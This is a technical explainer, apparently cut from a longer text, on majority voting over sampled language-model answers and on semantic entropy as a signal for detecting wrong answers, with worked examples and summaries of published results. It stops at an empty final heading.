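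*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of votes needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the gap quadruples the votes. By the paper's formula, about 38 votes guarantee a 95% chance of success when the gap is 0.4, but a gap of 0.1 takes about 600. These bounds are cautious, since 25 votes already give model A a 98.3% chance. In an alternative called best-of-n, a separate program scores the answers and returns the best. The number of attempts this method needs grows only with the inverse of the gap, so halving the gap doubles the attempts.

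The best temperature depends on the number of votes, as it does for pass@k. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that raising the temperature made single answers less accurate but improved the result of a very large vote, often up to a temperature of about 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower. A plausible reason is that a higher temperature spreads the wrong votes over more answers but also narrows the correct answer's lead, which a small vote may miss.

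### Estimating maj@k from stored answers

An evaluator with n answers to a question can estimate maj@k by holding a vote in every possible group of k answers and averaging the results, much as for pass@k. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, write the estimate as:

maj@k ≈ (1 / C(n, k)) Σ h(S), summed over every group S of k answers

Here h(S) is 1 if the correct answer alone gets the most votes, 1/t if it is one of t answers tied for first, and 0 otherwise. The value 1/t is the chance that a random tie-break picks the correct answer.

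Suppose the five stored answers are 18, 18, 26, 26 and 14, and the correct answer is 18. Of the ten possible groups of three, three contain both 18s and score 1. Four contain one 18, one 26 and the 14, so they end in a three-way tie and score 1/3. The other three contain both 26s, so 26 wins and they score 0. The estimate for maj@3 is (3 + 4/3)/10, or 43.3%.

An evaluator who had stored only the marks, two right and three wrong, could not have calculated this estimate. It would have been 30% if the three wrong answers had been identical and 50% if they had all been different. The range can be much wider. In an example from Gui and colleagues, eight of 20 answers are correct and each vote uses nine answers. The estimate is 20.5% if the wrong answers all agree and 97.8% if they all differ. An evaluator who may later want a voted score should therefore keep the extracted answers as well as the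 marks. An evaluator without them can only report the range or assume a pattern of errors. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), for example, assumes that each wrong answer is less probable than the one before it by a fixed ratio.

Trying every group quickly becomes impractical, since 64 answers can form about 151 billion groups of ten. Bahuguna draws 2,000 groups at random when there are more than 5,000 possible groups. Gui and colleagues instead calculate the exact average from how often each answer occurs, which was faster than drawing 2,000 groups in 14 of their 15 tests. As with pass@k, the estimate is imprecise when k is close to n.

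The definition should also include the rules for ties and missing answers. Bahuguna breaks ties alphabetically, which could favour option A on a multiple-choice test, although this affected the scores only in the third decimal place. Missing answers can matter more. If two of three responses end before giving an answer and the third is correct, the correct answer wins the vote. A model that often runs out of tokens can therefore get a respectable voted score, so the score should be reported with the share of responses that contained an answer.

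### Correct answers that lose the vote

If pass@k is higher than maj@k, the model has produced correct answers that the vote did not select. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the difference between the two scores the identifiability gap. pass@k keeps rising as long as some questions have a small chance of success, whereas voting levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, had already reported that voting levelled off quickly while pass@k kept improving.

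The gap between pass@k and maj@k at one value of k doesn't show whether more votes would close it. With five attempts and a single competing wrong answer, the gap is 16 points if the success rate per attempt is 0.7 and 60 points if it is 0.4. As votes are added, the first gap shrinks toward zero and the second widens toward 100 points. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by plotting maj@k against k, or by checking which answer is most common in a large sample.

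*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured how much a better selection method could improve on majority voting. Three models answered 150 questions, with 16 responses to each. The majority vote was correct 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present in only 43% of cases (95% interval, 32% to 56%), so no method of choosing among the responses could have helped in the other 57%.

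*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) turns this into a score for selection methods:

conversion efficiency = (method's accuracy − maj@k) / (pass@k − maj@k)

With the figures above, a method that reached 83% would have an efficiency of (83 − 78.4)/(87.7 − 78.4), or about 49%. The measure makes less sense on multiple-choice tests. Sixteen random guesses among four options include the correct one 99% of the time, so pass@k approaches 100% even for a model that only guesses, and no method can close most of the gap.

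Improving pass@k can make the majority vote worse. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) studied power sampling, a method that favours responses with a high overall probability under the model. Power sampling raised the total probability of correct responses, but it raised the probability of the strongest wrong answer more. If the correct answer goes from 35% to 40% while its main competitor goes from 30% to 55%, single-attempt accuracy and pass@k both improve, but a majority vote over many samples changes from right to wrong.

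### Whether the gain has shrunk

Voting now adds far fewer points on the tests that first made it popular. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested two Gemini 2.5 models, Flash-Lite and Pro. Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA with 20 samples, using about 20 times the tokens. Pro rose from 98% to 99.2% on MATH-500 with three samples and to 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times the tokens. Loo concludes that the method has become wasteful and may do harm, since Flash-Lite's MATH-500 score fell slightly with more than 15 samples.

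The evidence for harm is weak. Loo used 250 questions for Flash-Lite, so a change of 0.4 points is a single question. Loo also had a second model read the solutions and pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so that model's mistakes could explain a decline. The results for Pro can be read more favourably, because the method cut its error rate from 2% to 0.4%. This removed a large share of the remaining errors, but at most eight problems.

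*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) separates the effect of reasoning from other differences between models by running the same Qwen3 models with and without a long chain of reasoning. The study used two sizes of Qwen3 and four other open-weight models, with eight samples for each of 1,171 problems. On MATH-500, replacing a single sample with a majority vote over eight added 1.1 points for models that reasoned and 3.5 points for those that did not. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed about 25% of errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of errors for reasoning models and 9% for the rest.

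This is surprising, because reasoning also made the errors harder to outvote. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. On MATH-500 it was 51% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning and 38% without, and reasoning increased it in all ten comparisons of this kind. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 36.9% to 13.6%, leaving fewer where matching errors could decide the vote. On these problems, voting found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

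The smaller gain therefore seems to come mainly from higher starting scores. PaLM's 18-point gain in 2022 removed about 41% of its errors on GSM8K, but that was a different test and used 40 samples instead of eight, so the percentages don't show a trend. For someone deciding whether to pay for votes, the gain in points still matters most. One extra point isn't worth eight times the cost on routine questions, but it may be where each error is expensive. Althoubi's largest model has 32 billion parameters and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5, so neither study settles the question for the leading models of late 2026.

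### Repeating a test and voting within it

An evaluator who has five answers to each question can average their marks or take a majority vote. For model A, with one competing wrong answer, averaging gives an estimate of 70%, the accuracy a user gets by asking once. Voting gives an estimate of 83.7%, the accuracy of a system that asks five times and costs five times as much. A table that compares one model's voted score with another's single-answer score gives the first model more attempts at each question. A fair comparison gives both models the same number of votes or the same number of tokens.

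A voted score also changes from run to run. Combining five answers into one again leaves each question with a single mark, and the voted answer is correct with probability maj@5. For model A on 100 questions, the standard deviation of the voted score is 3.7 points. Averaging the same 500 answers instead estimates the model's single-answer accuracy with a standard error of 2.05 points. To measure how much the voted score varies, the evaluator has to repeat the whole vote or collect enough answers to use the estimator above.

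Voting usually makes model A steadier, but it can make a weaker model less steady. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. A vote of five samples is correct 44.6% of the time, which improves the expected score but also raises the variance of the mark from 0.19 to 0.25.

Potatmitis and colleagues compared ten reasoning strategies and found that self-consistency had the most run-to-run noise. They measured noise by standardizing the scores on each benchmark, calculating the variance over repeated runs and averaging it over the benchmarks. Self-consistency had a noise of 8.1, compared with 2.7 for a single reasoned answer, so its spread was about 1.7 times as large. It cost about five times as much as a single answer, but its cost varied the least of the ten.

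That result comes from one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and doesn't show that voting itself caused the noise. Self-consistency also averaged lower than a single reasoned answer, 22.7% against 27.9%, which suggests a problem in the setup. When Potatmitis and colleagues improved the prompts and the answer-extraction software, self-consistency's average rose from 22.8% to 41.0%, slightly above the 39.8% for a single answer. They report that the variation between runs stayed about the same. Their six tasks also include writing sonnets and computer programs, where two good responses rarely match, so there are few identical answers to count.

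### Weighted votes and early stopping

Wang and colleagues also tested a weighted vote, in which each response counted in proportion to the probability the model assigned to it. With PaLM-540B on GSM8K, this gave 59.9%, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. Multiplying the probabilities of many tokens penalizes long solutions, so they also tried adjusting for length. That gave 74.1%, almost the same as the plain vote, because the adjusted probabilities were all similar.

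Later attempts have done little better. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with weights based on signals such as token probabilities, response length and the model's own check of its answer. None of the 280 combinations gave a statistically significant improvement over plain voting. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when it differed it was right only 56.3% of the time. In the same 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on. The study covers only weights that need no extra computation, so a separate program that checks the solutions could still do better. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* describes a vote of this kind, which adds up a checker's estimated probabilities of correctness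 for each answer instead of counting responses.

An evaluator can save money without changing the result by stopping once the remaining votes can't affect the winner. In a vote of five, three matching answers are enough. Model A, with one competing wrong answer, would need 3.9 attempts on average instead of five, and model B would need three for its correct answers. Other methods stop sooner, with a small risk of changing the winner. Loo cites Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

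Bahuguna tested a simple stopping rule on GPQA Diamond. If at least 75% of the first eight answers agreed, the program returned the leading answer, and otherwise it took a vote of 64. For Qwen, this used an average of 40 samples per question and scored 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for always using 64. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* used signals from the first answer to decide whether to vote. This avoided 45% to 99% of the votes and kept about 98% of the accuracy, although the intervals around that figure were wide. Both methods use fewer samples, but neither helps when the model's most common answer is wrong, and the first few samples may agree on a wrong answer just as quickly as on a correct one.

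### Answers that are hard to count

Majority voting requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Suppose three of five responses correctly give a probability of one half but write it as "1/2", "0.5" and "50%", while the other two both say "2". If the software compares only the text, "2" wins with two votes. It therefore has to convert equivalent answers to a standard form before counting them. Gui and colleagues require the rule to work without knowing which answers are correct. If an evaluator merged different versions of the correct answer but left different versions of a wrong answer separate, the vote would favour the correct one in a way no user could reproduce.

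Even multiple-choice responses need cleaning before they are counted. One model gave 20 distinct answers on a test with four choices before Althoubi removed responses that matched none of the options. With essays, explanations and computer code, nearly every response has different text, so each answer gets one vote and the winner is random. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but suggested extending it to open text by measuring whether two responses agree or contradict each other. A second model can make this comparison, but its mistakes can split a correct majority or group different answers together.

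## Measuring disagreement between answers with semantic entropy

A majority vote keeps only the most common answer, but the other answers are informative too. A model that gives ten different dates for one event hasn't settled on an answer, and a user may want to know that before relying on any of them. Entropy measures this kind of disagreement. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

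entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more answers. For n equally likely answers, it is ln n, measured in nats. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which give a value in bits that is 1.44 times as large.

The entropy formula overstates disagreement when the answers are sentences, because one answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and replies "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%. Counted as three separate answers, the replies have an entropy of 0.94 nats, the same as if the second had been "Rome". Combining the two that mean Paris reduces it to 0.33. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) used this example to introduce semantic entropy, which is the entropy of a model's answers after those with the same meaning are grouped.

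### Grouping answers by meaning

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two sentences have the same meaning if each entails the other. "The service was launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service was launched in 1998", but the reverse doesn't hold, so they differ in meaning. Software can test for entailment with an entailment model, a language model that labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

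Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method to find confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the model answers again. It has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing group, testing entailment in both directions. If both tests succeed, add the answer to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
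4. Add up the probability in each group and calculate the entropy of the totals.

Suppose ten answers about the capital of Australia include six that mean Canberra, three that mean Sydney and one that means Melbourne. Using each group's share of the answers as its probability, the semantic entropy is:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

If all ten answers mean Canberra, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy is zero. If no two of the ten answers have exactly the same wording, counting distinct texts would give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, in both cases.

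Semantic entropy also depends on how the minority answers are divided, unlike the leading answer's share of the votes. Groups of 6 and 4 have an entropy of 0.67 nats, and groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have 1.23 nats, although the leading answer has 60% of the votes in both cases. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the entropy would still be 0.90 if the six answers had said Sydney and the three had said Canberra.

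### Token probabilities or counts

The example estimates each group's probability by counting answers. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy. Their main version uses the probability the model assigned to each answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. It adds up these probabilities within each group and divides by the total for all groups. If the three groups have totals of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, their shares are 75%, 17% and 8%, and the entropy is 0.72 nats instead of 0.90.

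As with weighted votes, this would penalize long answers if it weren't adjusted for length. Farquhar and colleagues adjust for length by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the mean is 0.9 regardless of the answer's length. They acknowledge that this adjustment has little theoretical justification.

Kuhn and colleagues had earlier used a different formula, which averages −ln p over the groups. For groups of 6, 3 and 1 answers, it gives 1.34 nats. They describe the formula as unbiased, but that would require drawing groups at random in proportion to their probability. Their procedure lists each group once, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. The 2024 formula weights each group by its probability.

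In practice, counting works about as well as using token probabilities. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the two versions gave almost identical group probabilities on average. Counting also works with commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities, which is why Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4.

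### Number of samples and temperature

The number of samples limits how high semantic entropy can go, because ten answers can't form more than ten groups. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives the range for five samples as 0 to 2.32 bits (1.61 nats). With ten samples, the maximum is 2.30 nats. A cut-off for "high" entropy therefore applies only to the number of samples used to set it.

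Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 was best for predicting which answers were wrong. Higher temperatures produced more varied but less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues instead sampled at a temperature of 1 and reported that the details of sampling made little difference. They also restricted sampling to the most likely tokens, which tends to remove rare meanings. They judged correctness on a separate answer generated at a temperature of 0.1, so the entropy describes the question rather than the answer a user sees.

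Some models' answers hardly vary even when sampling is on. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a reading test. For about 12% of the questions the model got wrong, all ten answers were identical, so the semantic entropy was zero. After they trained models on several wordings of each correct answer, fewer wrong answers had low entropy.

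### Deciding when two answers match

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that splitting equivalent answers into separate groups exaggerates disagreement, while merging different answers hides it. If the software splits the six Canberra answers into groups of 4 and 2, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28 nats. If it instead merges the Sydney and Melbourne answers, the entropy falls to 0.67 nats.

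Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, an entailment model much smaller than the model being tested. They checked it against 300 answers labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. Even at 92.7% accuracy, if errors were independent, ten equivalent answers would end up in one group only about half the time. Real errors probably cluster on awkward wordings, so the grouping should be more reliable than that for most questions and much less reliable for a few.

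Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 to compare sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with people's. But a larger model isn't always better. McCabe and colleagues compared several methods with a person's grouping of GPT-4o-mini's answers. On questions where the answers had more than one meaning, a small entailment model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs of answers, and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 84%.

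They also tested embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This method agreed with the person on 82% of pairs at its best settings but only 66% at the loosest, so the choice of similarity cut-off matters. Sentences with similar embeddings can also contradict each other, for example when they differ only in a date. Embeddings can be convenient when answers are in several languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a multilingual embedding model and groups answers with a similarity above 0.75, a cut-off that native speakers helped to choose. Entailment models can also need a cut-off. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in both directions.

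The entailment test usually needs the question as well as the answers. "Paris" alone is not a statement, so it can't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but as a reply to the question it means the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question before each answer. McCabe and colleagues left it out, and their small model still grouped answers about as well as GPT-4o-mini, which was given the question. Omitting the question is riskier for one-word answers than for full sentences, which repeat much of it.

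Strict entailment can also separate answers that a user would accept as the same. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave the full date when a television company launched its digital service and others gave only the year, so the method treated compatible answers as different. If seven of ten answers gave the date and three the year, the entropy would be 0.61 nats. A looser rule groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. That would merge the date with the year, but it would also match "in Europe" with both "in France" and "in Italy". Since the software compares each new answer only with the first member of a group, the result could then depend on the order of the answers.

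For some kinds of output, grouping answers by exact text works better than grouping them by entailment. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) studied commands that a model writes to operate other software. It measured how often a wrong command had higher entropy than a correct one, where 50% is no better than chance. In a test of one model, entailment grouping scored 60% and exact text matching scored 75%. Two commands are equivalent if they run the same function with equivalent inputs, which an entailment model isn't trained to recognize. *Anchor and Check* (2026) found a smaller difference on short factual answers. Switching from exact matching to a small entailment model lowered the same kind of score by 1.1 to 2.6 points.

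### Splitting long answers into claims

Two paragraphs can agree on some claims and differ on others. Sampling each sentence again doesn't solve this, because one version of a biography may describe the person's family where another describes their career. The entropy would then mostly reflect the choice of topic.

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by testing one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the software calculated the entropy of those three answers together with the original claim. The claim's score was the average entropy over the six questions. If more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", the software assigned the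 maximum entropy, because identical refusals would otherwise look like agreement.

Writing the questions was the main source of error. A question that doesn't address the claim can produce consistent answers about something else, or varied answers unrelated to whether the claim is true.

### Why few samples give too low a value

A small sample often misses rare meanings. In the Paris example, the model outputs "London" 10% of the time and the true semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. A set of ten answers contains no "London" 35% of the time, which makes the estimated entropy zero.

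The estimate is too low on average even when all the possible meanings are known. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, so that the true entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Two samples match half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and differ half the time, which gives 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value.

McCabe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pattern in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest has a probability of about 9%, so ten samples miss it about 40% of the time. In their experiments, estimates of semantic entropy were lower on average with ten samples than with 100, and using token probabilities didn't remove the bias.

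The simplest correction adds (number of groups − 1)/(2 × number of samples) to the entropy estimate. *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) applies this formula to animal signals. For ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, the correction adds 0.10, giving 1.00 nats. If all ten answers agree, it adds nothing, so it can't help when the sample has missed every alternative.

McCabe and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The share of answers whose meaning appears only once estimates how often the next answer would have a new meaning. For ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, that share is one in ten. The standard ecological correction reduces the three groups' probabilities to make room for unseen meanings and gives more weight to rare groups, which raises the entropy estimate to 1.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues' own version also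 uses the entailment scores to estimate the number of meanings. With ten samples, it came closer to the 100-sample value than plain counting did for all five models on all four sets of questions. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average squared error from 1.68 to 0.80. It can overestimate entropy when a very rare meaning appears among the first few answers.

The bias applies only to the calculation after grouping. If the entailment model often puts equivalent answers in separate groups, the final value can still be too high.

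### A Bayesian estimate

In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) consider every set of probabilities that could have produced the sampled answers. They calculate the entropy of each set and average these entropies, giving more weight to sets that fit the sample better.

Suppose there are K possible meanings and N samples, of which cⱼ have meaning j. The starting assumption is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every way of dividing the probability among the K meanings. Its parameter α controls how evenly it expects the probability to be divided, and α = 1 treats every division as equally likely. The average entropy is then:

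expected entropy = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + cⱼ)/(Kα + N)] ψ(α + cⱼ + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With two possible meanings and α = 1, two matching answers give an estimate of 0.46 nats and ten matching answers give 0.25. Using the raw counts gives zero both times, although ten matching answers are much stronger evidence of agreement than two.

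Ciosek and colleagues add three refinements:

- **Token probabilities set minimum values.** If the model generated "Paris" with a probability of 0.8, then the meaning Paris has a probability of at least 0.8, and the method rules out any division that gives it less. Even one sample is therefore informative. With only two possible meanings, the entropy in this example can't exceed 0.50 nats.
- **The number of meanings can be unknown.** The method estimates how common each value of K is from a separate set of questions, then averages over the values that are consistent with the sample. Ciosek and colleagues used 200 questions for this.
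- **The number of samples can vary.** The method also calculates how uncertain its estimate is. It keeps sampling until that uncertainty is small enough, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones.

On average, this method needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to detect errors equally well. The advantage was largest with very few samples, and by five samples the methods often performed equally well. The minimum values require token probabilities, so if a model hides them, users can apply only the simpler formula based on counts.

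### Cost

Ten samples mean ten generated answers, plus an eleventh if the user sees a separate low-temperature answer. The number of entailment tests depends on how many groups form, since each comparison takes up to two tests:

| Case | Answers sampled | Entailment tests (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equivalent answers | 10 | 18 |
| Groups of 6, 3 and 1, larger groups found first | 10 | 24 |
| Ten different answers | 10 | 90 |
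| Biography with seven claims | 126 | 504 |

The biography also takes 15 calls to split the text and write the questions.

The tests add little computing time if a small entailment model runs them. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that comparing a pair of answers takes less time than generating one token with the main model. Ten answers could require 90 tests if they all differ in meaning, but the ten in their study formed fewer than four groups on average, so most questions needed far fewer tests. If a commercial model compares the answers, however, each test is another paid call.

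Embeddings avoid this growth because, as *HEDGE* (2025) notes, the software processes each answer once and then compares lists of numbers. To group large collections of claims, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses embeddings to find the claims most similar to each one and tests only those for entailment. For 1,000 claims, checking the ten most similar would take 20,000 tests instead of about two million.

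For ordinary questions, generating the answers usually takes more compute than comparing them. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods of detecting false answers and found that collecting the evidence, such as extra samples, often took most of the compute.

### Predicting semantic entropy without sampling

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids repeated sampling by estimating semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model calculates at each layer while processing text. The estimate comes from a probe, a small program trained to predict semantic entropy from those numbers.

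To train a probe, they generated one answer to each question at temperature 0 and saved a hidden state. They then sampled ten answers at temperature 1, calculated the semantic entropy by counting, and labelled the question "high" or "low". The probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability that the entropy is high. Training requires only questions and the model's replies, so correct answers aren't needed.

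Once trained, the probe needs only one answer from the model. It can also work before the model starts answering, using the hidden state at the last token of the question, so a system could decline the question or look up information before generating an answer. These early predictions were only slightly less accurate than those made at the end of an answer.

Kossen and colleagues checked that the probe responds to changes in the model's uncertainty by giving Llama-2-7B a passage that contained the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its measured semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages. The results on BioASQ are less convincing because many of its questions need only a yes or no, which limits how many meanings the answers can have. A probe could score well there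 just by recognizing that type of question.

Probes trained to predict semantic entropy detected errors less accurately than full sampling, but on unfamiliar types of question they did better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. They also require access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial services, and each model needs its own probe.

Hidden states may contain signs of uncertainty that sampled answers don't reveal. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen model that kept giving the same wrong answer to a mathematics question. The semantic entropy of its answers was low, but its hidden state resembled those associated with uncertainty. A semantic entropy probe would be trained to ignore that sign, because the question would be labelled "low" on the basis of the matching answers.

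## When disagreement signals error and when it does not

People usually measure disagreement between a model's answers to the same question because they take it as a sign that the model is uncertain and that the answer a user sees is more likely to be wrong. A system could then withhold the answer, look up the facts or pass the question to a person. But this inference can fail, because answers that differ can all be right and answers that agree can all be wrong.

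### Ranking and calibration

Researchers often test the inference with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two wrong answers have semantic entropies of 0.90 and 0, and two right answers have 0.33 and 0. Of the four possible pairs, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in two, the lower in one and the same in one, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.625.

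A confidence measure is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are right at every level, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A measure that gave every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 98% would have a perfect AUROC but very poor calibration. With repeated samples, the usual confidence score is the vote share, the fraction of answers that agree with the most common one.

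Models A and B from the first section show that disagreement can be uninformative. A has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. If its wrong answers to a question are all the same, its vote share is about 70% on every question, so the vote share can't be used to tell which individual answers are wrong. With many samples, A's most common answer is nearly always right, so a 70% vote share also understates the confidence that answer deserves. B always repeats itself, so its vote share is 100% on every question, but it is right on only 70% of them. Disagreement has an AUROC of 0.5 for both models. It helps identify errors only if it varies between questions and is greater where the model is wrong.

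### Evidence that disagreement predicts error

In a 2024 *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy predicts errors. They tested six open-weight Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. The researchers withheld the background passages that come with some of the questions, because with them the models would have made too few errors to study. The table gives averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

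| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping answers by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown a list of its own sampled answers and asked whether the main one is true. The classifier learned from examples of right and wrong answers, and it did worse on types of question missing from its training.

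An AUROC of 0.790 means that, given one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about four times in five. The figure stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in current models. All the measures were tested on every kind of error, including consistent ones that semantic entropy isn't meant to detect, so Farquhar and colleagues treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects arbitrary errors.

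In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether vote share is calibrated. They introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and put each question to four OpenAI models 100 times at a temperature of 1. They grouped answers with the same text and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for all four models, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. When the same models gave their confidence as a percentage, it was consistently higher than their accuracy.

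SimpleQA is a favourable test, because its writers made sure each question had a single indisputable answer. Two other features could distort the calibration results. The writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, which makes similar models look overconfident. Grouping answers by exact text makes models look underconfident, because it separates different wordings of one answer and lowers the vote share. The close match for o1-preview could partly reflect these two effects cancelling out.

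Models can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that o1-mini and o1-preview may do this more often because reasoning helps them recognize when they don't know something. In Wei and colleagues' results, o1-mini left 28.5% of questions unanswered, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini.

### Disagreement compared with stated confidence

A broader comparison from June 2026 is less favourable to semantic entropy. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, with five samples per question for the methods that needed them. These are the AUROC values for seven of the methods, averaged over the question-answering datasets:

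| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
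| Classifier trained on hidden states (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

SelfCheckGPT tests whether the other samples support or contradict the main answer. In self-evaluation, the model labels its own answer true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to "false".

Li and colleagues conclude that comparing samples is generally more informative than asking a model for its confidence. On Llama-3.2-3B, stated confidence averaged 0.58 across all tasks, while word overlap and two versions of SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.68 to 0.69. But stated confidence beat semantic entropy on three of the four models, and on Qwen3-14B it beat every method that compares samples. Self-evaluation and the token probabilities of a single answer both beat semantic entropy on all four models, and neither requires extra samples.

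Several differences could explain why semantic entropy did so much worse than in 2024. OpenHalDet uses five samples instead of ten, newer models, and a wider range of tasks, including multiple-choice questions and questions with a passage. On mathematics, where semantic entropy scored only 0.51 to 0.62, the models wrote out their reasoning. An entailment test on whole solutions could easily treat two solutions as different because their steps differ, even when they reach the same number. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li and colleagues measured values in between, from 0.66 to 0.78, for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions closer to those in the 2024 study.

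### Errors that every sample repeats

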